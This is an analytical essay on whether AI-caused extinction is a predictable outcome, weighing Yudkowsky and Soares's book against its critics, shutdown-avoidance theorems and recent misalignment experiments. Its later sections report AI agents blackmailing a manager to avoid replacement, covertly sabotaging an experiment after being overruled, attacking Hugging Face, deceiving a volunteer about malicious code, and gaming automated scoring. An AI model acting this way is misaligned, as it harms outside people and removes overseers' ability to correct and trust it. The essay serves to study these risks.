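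The main easy call in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the conditional prediction that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book also argues that someone will eventually build one unless governments step in, because companies are trying to, AI can speed up the research, and no law of physics prevents it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the companies as in a "high-stakes race to the bottom". Together, the two claims imply that unless governments step in, the race will end in extinction, whoever is ahead and however long it lasts.

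Calling a prediction easy doesn't make it easy. Quirk searched the book for the phrase and listed twelve examples, about half of which concern what advanced AI will be like or will do. The others are predictions that someone could have made in the past, such as a prediction in 1975 that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. These look easy partly because Yudkowsky and Soares chose them with hindsight. Even so, one of them failed, because the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived when her airliner broke up about ten kilometres above the ground in 1972. Years before the book, Yudkowsky wrote in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* that propositions about the future that seem forced should be relatively rare. To tell whether the prediction of AI catastrophe is one of them, we need to know what makes an outcome independent of its path.

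### The odds on a wheel

Henri Poincaré and several others studied one way this can happen. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens explains it using a wheel of fortune with equal red and black sections and a fixed pointer. Suppose the starting speed of a spin determines where the wheel stops. A slightly faster spin carries the wheel slightly further, so the possible speeds fall into narrow bands that alternately produce red and black.

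Strevens calls a process *microconstant* if the same proportion of starting points leads to a given outcome in every small range (though not so small that it fits inside one band). He calls this proportion the *strike ratio*, and for red it is one half. To get the odds from the strike ratio, we also need the spread of speeds to be smooth, so that each red band has nearly the same probability as the black band beside it. Red and black are then nearly equally likely overall.

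For example, suppose a croupier always spins the wheel so that its rim moves at between 200 and 300 centimetres per second. This range contains an even number n of equally wide bands, starting with a red one. She prefers fast spins, so the probability density of her speeds rises steadily from zero at 200 to its highest value at 300. Each black band is then more likely than the red band just below it by 2/n². There are n/2 such pairs, which puts black ahead by 1/n in total, so

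P(red) = 1/2 − 1/(2n).

If another croupier prefers slow spins to the same degree, the minus sign becomes a plus.

| Bands | Chance of red, fast spins preferred | Chance of red, slow spins preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 50.5% |

With two bands, the odds depend heavily on who spins the wheel, but with a hundred, they differ by only one percentage point between croupiers with opposite habits. Schwarz says in *Microequiprobability* that any "reasonably smooth" spread of spins gives about the same odds, which is why Poincaré's approach is known as the *method of arbitrary functions*.

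This makes the odds predictable, but not the next spin. An easy call also needs a strike ratio close to 0 or 1. Black would be an easy call on a wheel with 99 black sections for every red one, and predicting that a lottery ticket will lose is a more extreme case.

The method also fails if the spread isn't smooth. When the bands are one centimetre per second wide, a croupier who could control the speed to within a tenth of that could get red every time. Eberhard Hopf, who developed the method in the 1930s, pointed out that the bands get narrower at higher speeds, so in the limit the method would work even with a very uneven spread. Strevens replies that people don't spin wheels at unlimited speeds, so something else has to support the assumption of smoothness.

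Strevens relies on how often people have spun wheels at different speeds, and Gallow relies on reasonable degrees of belief. The philosopher Jacob Rosenthal relies on the proportion of possible starting states that lead to the outcome, provided that proportion is about the same in every region that isn't too small. Schwarz complains that an earlier book by Strevens doesn't explain what the probabilities of the starting points represent. This worry is minor for roulette, where there are plenty of spins to look at, but serious for superintelligence, which nobody has built.

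### Paths that converge

On the wheel, a tiny difference in speed changes the result, but in other processes large differences disappear along the way. In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher used such a process to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. If 100 males and 300 females produce 600 young, males have six offspring on average and females have two, because each of the young has one father and one mother. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and if they pass this tendency on, males will become more common. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* explains that the advantage fades as the numbers become equal, and that the same reasoning applies in reverse if there are more males than females.

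The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) that Fisher explained the equal numbers of sons and daughters without tracing what actually happened, by showing that the population would have got there from a wide range of starting points. Fisher's argument still depends on conditions such as random mating. Sober stresses in *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* that a model of this kind predicts what will happen if its conditions hold, but not when or how often they hold. In some fig wasps, for instance, brothers mate with their sisters inside the fig where they hatched, and mothers have far more daughters than sons.

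The ice cube in hot water is like Fisher's population, because it melts from almost any starting arrangement of molecules. Stockfish is different from both because it wins by responding to whatever its opponent plays, so a good move against it changes the course of the game but seldom the result.

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem applied similar ideas to history, proposing that the less sensitive an event is to initial conditions, the more necessary and less contingent it is. On this account an event can have causes, including people's choices, without being necessary. It can also be nearly necessary even if determinism is false. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* uses her definition to ask whether we were bound to end up where we are, in the sense that all or most possible paths converge there.

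Whether an outcome can be predicted without knowing the path depends on how one describes the outcome, a theme of Ben-Menahem's *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). If Gavrilo Princip had missed his target in Sarajevo in June 1914, there would probably have been no general war in Europe that August, but there might well have been one within ten years. AI Frontiers likewise describes the easy call broadly at first, as humanity losing control of superhuman AI with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival, and later more narrowly, as everyone dying. More paths lead to the first outcome than to the second, so the first could be an easy call even if the second isn't.

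Before accepting that an outcome is robust, one should check that most starting points lead to it, that this holds under different assumptions about how likely each starting point is, and that nobody can easily steer towards an exception, as the skilled croupier did.

### Do most starting points lead to disaster?

Adler divides Yudkowsky and Soares's case into three claims: that superintelligence will end up with goals its makers didn't intend, that it will achieve those goals best without thriving humans, and that it will be capable enough to get its way. Even if each claim were 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be only 73% likely, so the conclusion is an easy call only if each claim is a very easy one.

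The argument about goals resembles the lottery example. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mind could steer the world in many directions, few of which lead to a future full of happy, free people. They therefore think it is easy to predict that most powerful AI systems created by methods like today's would not choose such a future. Such a system could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land.

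*IABIED misc discussion thread*, in which readers debate the book, contains a good reply. The original poster grants that a narrow target is easier to miss than a wide one, but points out that this doesn't show that people aiming at it will miss. Another reader calls the mistake a "random potshot" fallacy. Almost all possible key shapes won't open your front door, but a locksmith can cut one that will. The number of bad shapes would make failure likely only if the locksmith cut keys at random.

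Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution to argue that developers will miss their target. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who found energy-rich food, and they evolved a taste for sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. Training likewise rewards an AI system for its outward behaviour, and the drives that produce good behaviour in training may produce something very different once the system has more options. If this is right, developers can test a system only in conditions that differ from those it will later face.

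The claim about capability relies on the comparison with Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans at war with a superintelligence to be like cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Computer chips switch much faster than neurons fire, and an AI system could copy itself in minutes and discover weapons that nobody has thought of. It needs only one of many possible routes to victory.

But Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent. A grandmaster would expect to beat it if it played without its queen and both rooks. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and one of his questions is whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The AI would start in a world where people own the laboratories and factories. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents with an interest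 in stopping any one of them from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could cooperate with one another instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to history, where groups with much better technology have usually won. Strevens offers a useful test of whether to expect such a pattern to continue, which is whether something explains it. In his example, 20 of an imaginary country's 200 presidents were called James, but there is no reason to expect the same share in the next 200. If half the balls in an urn are red, however, about half of any long series of future draws will probably be red, because the urn's contents explain the pattern. Superior weapons help explain victories, so the historical pattern is more like the urn than the presidents. But other causes also contributed. The Aztecs, whom Yudkowsky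 and Soares mention, faced smallpox and a large army of the Spaniards' local allies as well as guns.

The easy call is therefore most convincing for a system that is far more capable than people and already has many ways to act. But the first dangerous system in a race might be only somewhat more capable than people. Kraus doubts that such a system could quickly invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrative story. If it couldn't, people might stop it and learn from the experience.

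### Would another spread change the result?

Suppose only one in a thousand of the goals an AI system could have would be safe for people. If the safe goals are scattered evenly among the rest, any smooth probability distribution over the possible goals makes an unsafe goal about 99.9% likely. If the safe goals are clustered together, and training produces one of them nine times in ten, an unsafe goal is only 10% likely. So the proportion of safe goals doesn't by itself determine how likely an unsafe goal is.

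Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that training gives developers fine control over how a system turns out. (They work at Mechanize, which they say critics accuse of helping to destroy the world.) Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. *Gradient descent*, the usual way of training AI models, directly adjusts every number inside the model. They therefore think it resembles human learning, whose results can be predictable, more than evolution. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

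Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes, and no companies that needed useful products and had to comply with the law. He also considers it an open question how hard it is to give AI systems the intended goals.

These objections show that evolution is a poor guide to how AI systems' goals are distributed, but they do not show that the distribution is favourable. Fine control over a model's behaviour in training does not guarantee control over what it would do with far more power. The lending example is also less reassuring than it looks, because people who have learned a moral rule sometimes find ways around it when they become rich enough to gain from doing so. The next question is whether evidence from weak systems carries over to powerful ones.

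Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. Because of this gap, every safety method has to work the first time it matters. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth. Nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, whereas nuclear engineers know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs away.

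Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it can't take over the world. AI systems could spend a long time in a similar position, during which people would notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy about enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. The analogy illustrates the claim without supporting it, because it assumes that the owners learn nothing while the dragons are growing.

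So the prediction depends on the speed of progress unless owners would learn nothing useful. Kraus suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sudden jump in ability, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. They may be right, but a forecast that requires such a jump depends on the path.

Some critics think AI systems will turn out much like people. Barnett and colleagues note that the bad behaviour listed in the book's online supplement, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, is recognizably human, and infer that the systems don't have alien drives. A commenter on their essay replies that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because they would probably want things that others don't. Human goals might make extinction less likely without making it any easier for people to keep control.

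### Who can steer?

The prediction that an ice cube will melt depends on nobody putting it in a freezer, which would be easy to do. Losing the lottery is harder to prevent, because you could be sure of winning only by buying a ticket for every combination of numbers, which usually costs more than the prize is worth.

To avoid catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to monitor the most powerful AI chips and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. They consider this much cheaper than fighting the Second World War, and Adler reports their estimate that the Allies' mobilization cost six trillion dollars in today's money. He says the United States spends a few billion a year on its main programme against the spread of nuclear weapons, though the advances people gave up under an AI treaty would probably be a greater loss than the money spent on it.

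If such a treaty is possible, extinction is not an easy call all things considered, because a determined group of governments can avoid it with tolerable sacrifices. It is an easy call only under the condition in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

If a single company stops, its rivals can carry on and take its customers, much as a shortage of males in Fisher's population tends to correct itself. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, therefore favours promises like "I'll stop if they stop too." Such an agreement changes the conditions that keep the race going, as inbreeding changes the balance of the sexes in fig wasps. The outcome of a race may therefore be predictable only if each company acts alone.

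Kraus's last of three questions is what happens before anyone builds superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI system called Sable that can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Its makers carry out no real safety tests, and hundreds of companies adopt it. Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI system. Kraus finds this implausible because people would probably have seen job losses, autonomous weapons or bioterrorism by then, and public alarm could lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", but Kraus says that generalization would need a book of its own.

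They could also reply that Sable is only an example. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that they present the story with suitable caveats, and Quirk worries that readers will argue over its details and believe they have refuted the book. An objection to one path barely weakens a claim about nearly all of them. But Kraus's objection applies to other paths too. If public alarm or better security would block many of them, then it isn't true that nearly all paths lead to the same outcome.

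Once a dangerous system exists, the question is whether people could steer away from disaster with less effort than the system would need to steer towards it. Kraus lists several measures that would help. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could make pathogens harder to obtain, and cheap language models could check other systems' messages for signs of malice. People could also use moderately capable AI systems to work out how to align stronger ones.

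Yudkowsky and Soares think that any AI system clever enough to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is useful enough to help and safe enough not to kill anybody. Adler points out that a plan to detect a bad system early and switch it off would also have to work the first time it mattered. He is torn, because it seems to him that some such scheme should add safety. It probably would, which casts doubt on the claim that the outcome is easy to predict but isn't enough to be reassuring.

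### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

So far the argument has concerned a takeover by superintelligence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes this *decisive* kind of catastrophe from an *accumulative* kind, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock makes it collapse for good. Vredenburgh used this distinction against the model of survival stories. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

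She illustrates accumulative catastrophe with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices give hackers a way into power networks. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together. Regional conflicts become larger wars.

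The two kinds of catastrophe perform differently on the tests of robustness. In the decisive case, as Kasirzadeh describes it, a single system gains resources and uses them to gain more, without a natural check like the lack of prey that limits a population of predators. If such a system resists every attempt to stop it, the outcome is the same whatever people try. But that outcome depends entirely on somebody having built the system, which gives governments an obvious place to intervene.

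An accumulative catastrophe could become easy to predict at a late stage. After a long drought, a forest ranger can be confident that a fire will come without knowing whose cigarette will start it. Similarly, once society is fragile enough, almost any large shock might cause it to collapse. It is much less clear that most paths lead to such fragility. Kasirzadeh calls her scenario a "perfect storm", meaning a rare combination of circumstances. An outcome that needs a rare combination is sensitive to its starting conditions. She also allows for partial recoveries along the way.

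Critics might object that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing all chance of recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, so a local failure can quickly become global, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. Such interconnection is a good reason to expect larger disruptions, but not by itself permanent ones, and the world also recovered from the pandemic.

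People can steer away from an accumulative catastrophe at many points, for example by securing power grids or limiting surveillance. But one measure alone may not be enough, and it is hard to notice that the margin of safety is shrinking. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends separate monitoring of different sectors with shared data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. She accepts that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that a threshold is near. Until they do, forecasters can't tell whether society is in a lasting decline or a temporary setback.

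If both routes were likely, catastrophe would be a more robust outcome than it is in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because stopping short of superintelligence would not be enough to avoid it. But evidence for one route is not evidence for the other. A society could be too fragile to survive a cyberattack even if all its AI systems did what their users wanted.

### Does the story fit any evidence?

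Barnett and colleagues' most general complaint is that nothing could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares take bad behavior by AI systems as a sign of alien drives, but respond to friendly behavior by saying that training rewarded it, so it reveals little about what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence.

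Some commenters objected to the essay's demand for experiments. One wrote that dangerous behaviour might not appear, or might be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable, and that a chain of reasoning can be good evidence about something that hasn't happened yet. It can, but the reasoning needs premises, and at least some of those should have consequences that people can check in advance.

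A robust outcome can come about in many ways, so the theory can allow for several without being suspect for that reason. An ice cube melts whether or not anyone stirs the water. But people have watched many ice cubes melt, and they understand how heat flows. Fisher's argument also makes predictions that biologists can check well before the numbers of males and females become equal. For example, in a population with too few males, parents who have more sons should have more grandchildren.

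A comparable prediction about AI would concern the direction of change as systems improve. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them. It would be some evidence against the easy call if fixes kept working as models became more capable, and some evidence for it if each generation needed new fixes and hid its faults better. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that neither trend proves anything about systems beyond the gap. But if they treat bad behaviour as strong evidence about superintelligence and good behaviour as almost none, they need to explain the difference. Part of the explanation might be that a system with hidden goals has a reason to behave well while people are watching.

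Barnett and colleagues weaken their complaint that the theory fits any evidence when they say that it would "most naturally predict" that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If the theory predicts that, it is testable and has done badly. The comparison with cookies also has a problem, because we trust the colleague based on how much we know about people who bring cookies to work, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. The good behaviour of weaker systems is therefore reassuring only to the extent that stronger ones will resemble them.

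## Loss of control: the evidence for the conditional claims

Whether stronger AI systems will behave like weaker ones is partly an empirical question, and there is much more evidence on it than in 2024. Researchers have put AI agents in situations where misbehaving would help them, changed one condition at a time, and counted how often the agents misbehaved. In July 2026, agents being tested also acted against real people and companies. Much of this evidence bears on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

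### Instrumental convergence as a probabilistic law

A robot can't fetch coffee, make paperclips or prove theorems once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that certain means raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the usual candidates: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, gaining resources and information, improving one's cognitive abilities and keeping options open. Many of these, if not all, are forms of power.

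Stated as a probabilistic causal law, the claim is that if a system has goals and can work out what serves them, it will probably seek power, for most goals and in most situations. To test this, we need to know which systems, goals and situations it covers.

Tarsney assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning it always chooses the option with the best average result by the standard of its own goals. Language models on their own are not much like this, but companies build them into agents that plan and carry out tasks. A claim about "most goals" requires a way of counting goals, so Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by treating them as random, such that swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals. The claim is also limited to situations in which the agent can gain more power and the benefit outweighs what the agent gives up to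 get it.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) also treats the claim as conditional, and notes that agents with different goals may instead adopt different means. It concludes that the philosophical criticisms do not remove the safety concern but change what researchers have to show. It measures the share of a model's answers, across six kinds of task, that another model scores above one half for the suspect kind of reasoning. This captures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do given the opportunity.

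Thorstad also sees a gap between finding power useful and pursuing it, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for premise (1) that relies on instrumental convergence has to close both this gap and the one between wanting some power and wanting enough of it to disempower humanity.

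### A theorem about shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove something of this kind. Its agent acts in a *Markov decision process*, a world with a finite number of states in which each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

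They define a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, with an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states can choose the better one, which has an average reward of 2/3.

The theorem compares two states. Once we relabel the states, the first offers every course of events that the second does, and perhaps more. If we reshuffle any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Under further conditions, a similar result holds for which action is best. Being switched off leaves only one option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

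A simple count makes this plausible. Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run and can settle permanently in any of five states, one of which is "off". If the five rewards are all different, "off" gets the highest in a fifth of the possible ways of assigning them to the states, so 80% of the assignments favour staying on. With a thousand states, 99.9% do. Turner and colleagues apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who stays alive can reach thousands of different states. Most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, although most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

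"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges its theorem's limits. The theorem covers optimal agents in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. It gives equal weight to every reshuffling of rewards among states, but developers try to choose good rewards. The paper conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and says that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking, as the paper defines it, would disempower anyone else.

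Thorstad first objects that proving an agent would avoid shutdown does little to show that it would disempower humanity. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also do better by staying on. Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states and the other four states in the five-state example remain, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 96% of the reshufflings, so most reward functions favour going there. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers can solve the problem by offering their systems a Dreamland. Thorstad has more sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent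 would see that the 96 states are practically the same and value them alike, but in that case the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

He also points out that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not reshuffled ones. If it values being off at 3 and no other state above 2, it will switch itself off. The reshufflings matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead, and the theorem doesn't cover how training works. The argument that safe goals are rare has the same weakness, because a count of goals or reshufflings doesn't give a probability.

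These objections seem right if the theorem is meant to support a forecast. It still shows that an ordinary goal can be enough to make a system resist being switched off, without a survival instinct or human-like ambition. Avoiding shutdown is therefore a tendency in Mill's sense, which other causes, including good training, may counteract.

Tarsney defends a more general version that doesn't assume agents collect rewards over time. He proves that power is useful for most goals in several precise senses, but also that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, if one option offers money and another offers knowledge, each may provide something the other lacks. This problem shrinks when an agent can gain near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve almost any goal. The law is therefore most predictive for systems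 far more powerful than any that researchers can test.

### Experiments that change one condition

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies as email agents in fictional businesses, with access to confidential data and nobody overseeing their messages. The researchers varied whether the agent's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether it faced replacement. In one scenario, the agent learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that the experiments deliberately left the models few options. The 96% is therefore the probability of blackmail conditional on very restrictive circumstances.

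*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeats the blackmail scenario with seven smaller models, running each 100 times. (A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) The paper also tests five of the models on a version with three extra lines of instructions, including the statement that all strategies are acceptable.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Blackmail rate | Rate with extra lines |
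| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 28% | 61% |
| Ministral | 8 | 18% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 | 4% | not given |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 3% | not given |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0% | 0% |

Because everything else stayed the same, adding the lines was an intervention. It raised Ministral's rate by 50 percentage points but made almost no difference to three other models. "Permission causes blackmail" is therefore true of some models and apparently not of others, much as smoking would be a mixed cause of cancer if Dupré's gene existed. The average effect across all five models would be a bad prediction for any of them.

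Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that, in a test similar to the blackmail one, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. If such behaviour were simply a means to an end, one might expect the name to make no difference. They suspect that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so they think the model fell back on habits from fiction when it had to act on its own with software tools. If they are right, the blackmail rates are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than they appear, though blackmail by a system imitating fiction would be just as harmful.

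### Do newer models misbehave less?

Newer Claude models misbehave much less on the original test. Anthropic says its models have not blackmailed anyone in the tests since Claude Haiku 4.5, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments that help to explain the change. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical in situations much like the tests. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They then used conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on these produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text, even though they resembled the tests much less.

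In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

These are interventions too, and they count against the idea that capable agents will seek power whatever their developers do. However, Anthropic was testing its own products, and one of its findings is a reason not to take low scores at face value. Training on situations similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But the training changed the model's disposition less than its score, since in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training.

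Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for new kinds of failure. In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its superiors have overruled it. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and used another model to classify the results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took a covert action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Open disobedience was much more common. In at least some runs, every model blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told its colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 8 runs, 4.6 in 13, 4.7 in 2 and 4.8 in 5, so the number didn't steadily rise or fall from version to version.

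These figures are rough because each model had 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of secret sabotage is about 34% to 74%, and a model that never secretly sabotaged in its 20 runs could have a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models, because they developed the scenario by trying it on some models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, until they found something interesting. Another model might behave worse in a scenario developed for it.

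Newer models from at least one company do better on the 2025 test, but researchers who search for new failures still find them. Nobody can combine these results into an overall trend, because that would require testing old and new models on the same varied set of situations, including some that developers had not seen.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In both the break-in at Hugging Face and the British evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online, developers or testers wanted to measure the agents' ability to solve security problems, not to study misbehaviour.

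OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on such problems on 8 July, intending to isolate them from one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

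The frequencies depend heavily on the reference class. About 58% of the agents that communicated took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of all the agents did. Neither figure is the probability that an agent with an ordinary task would attack a company, because the agents that tried to communicate had usually received an impossible task by mistake, and one of the models involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

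The evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was smaller and had clearer counts. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
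| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

That is 21% of the runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, and the volunteer refused. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The tasks were hard, and faulty instructions sometimes led an agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But AISI also reports that in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task legitimately.

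The percentages are less informative than they seem because the cases weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. At OpenAI, a single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the agents' message board while it was active. Like the radium atoms with a hidden switch, 700 agents that influence one another are closer to one case than to 700 independent ones. If one or two of them had behaved differently at the start, the count might have been close to zero.

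The incidents fit instrumental convergence in one respect. Nobody gave the agents the goal of deceiving volunteers or attacking Hugging Face. They seem to have done these things to complete a task or get a good score. But METR also found agents that took part in risky tests for the benefit of the group, even though this lowered their own chances of success. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done that, so these agents don't fit the simple picture of a single-minded maximizer very well.

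Both reports involve impossible tasks, which suggests that giving a capable agent an impossible task makes unauthorized behaviour more likely. This causal law is plausible, but two incidents can't establish it. Neither organization deliberately varied whether the tasks were possible, and impossible tasks may also keep agents busy for longer, giving them more time to do something unauthorized. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the same models in similar situations to see whether the behaviour recurs. Ideally, METR thinks, they should also be able to retrain models without certain parts of the training data to find out what those parts contribute.

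### From tests to deployment

Even a well-established causal law may hold only where somebody tested it. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of *transportability*, which specifies when an experimental result from one setting can be used to calculate an effect in another. In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in how common certain background conditions B are. Then

P\*(E | do(C)) = the sum, over all B, of P(E | do(C) and B) × P\*(B),

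where an asterisk marks a probability in the new setting. The experiment supplies the effect of C in each set of conditions, and a survey of the new setting supplies how common each set is. This is the weighted average that made the smokers and non-smokers of Whickham comparable, except that the weights now come from somewhere else.

Suppose that agents with internet access misbehave in 40% of runs when the task is impossible and 1% when it is possible. If half the tasks in an evaluation are impossible, the overall rate is 20.5%. If only 2% of the tasks in ordinary use are impossible, the rate there will be

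0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.8%.

Applying the 20.5% to ordinary use would overestimate the danger more than tenfold. But the 1.8% is right only if the two settings are otherwise alike in every way that matters, and they differ in several. AISI notes that the public doesn't have open, unfiltered access to these models, and it has found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Lynch and colleagues mention one case from real use. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This case shows that such behaviour can happen in deployment, but not how often, because nobody has counted the agents that had work rejected and didn't retaliate.

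The most troublesome difference is whether the model thinks it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of an evaluation's runs, the evaluators will measure a rate of about 2%. In ordinary use, where it never suspects a test, the rate will be 20%.

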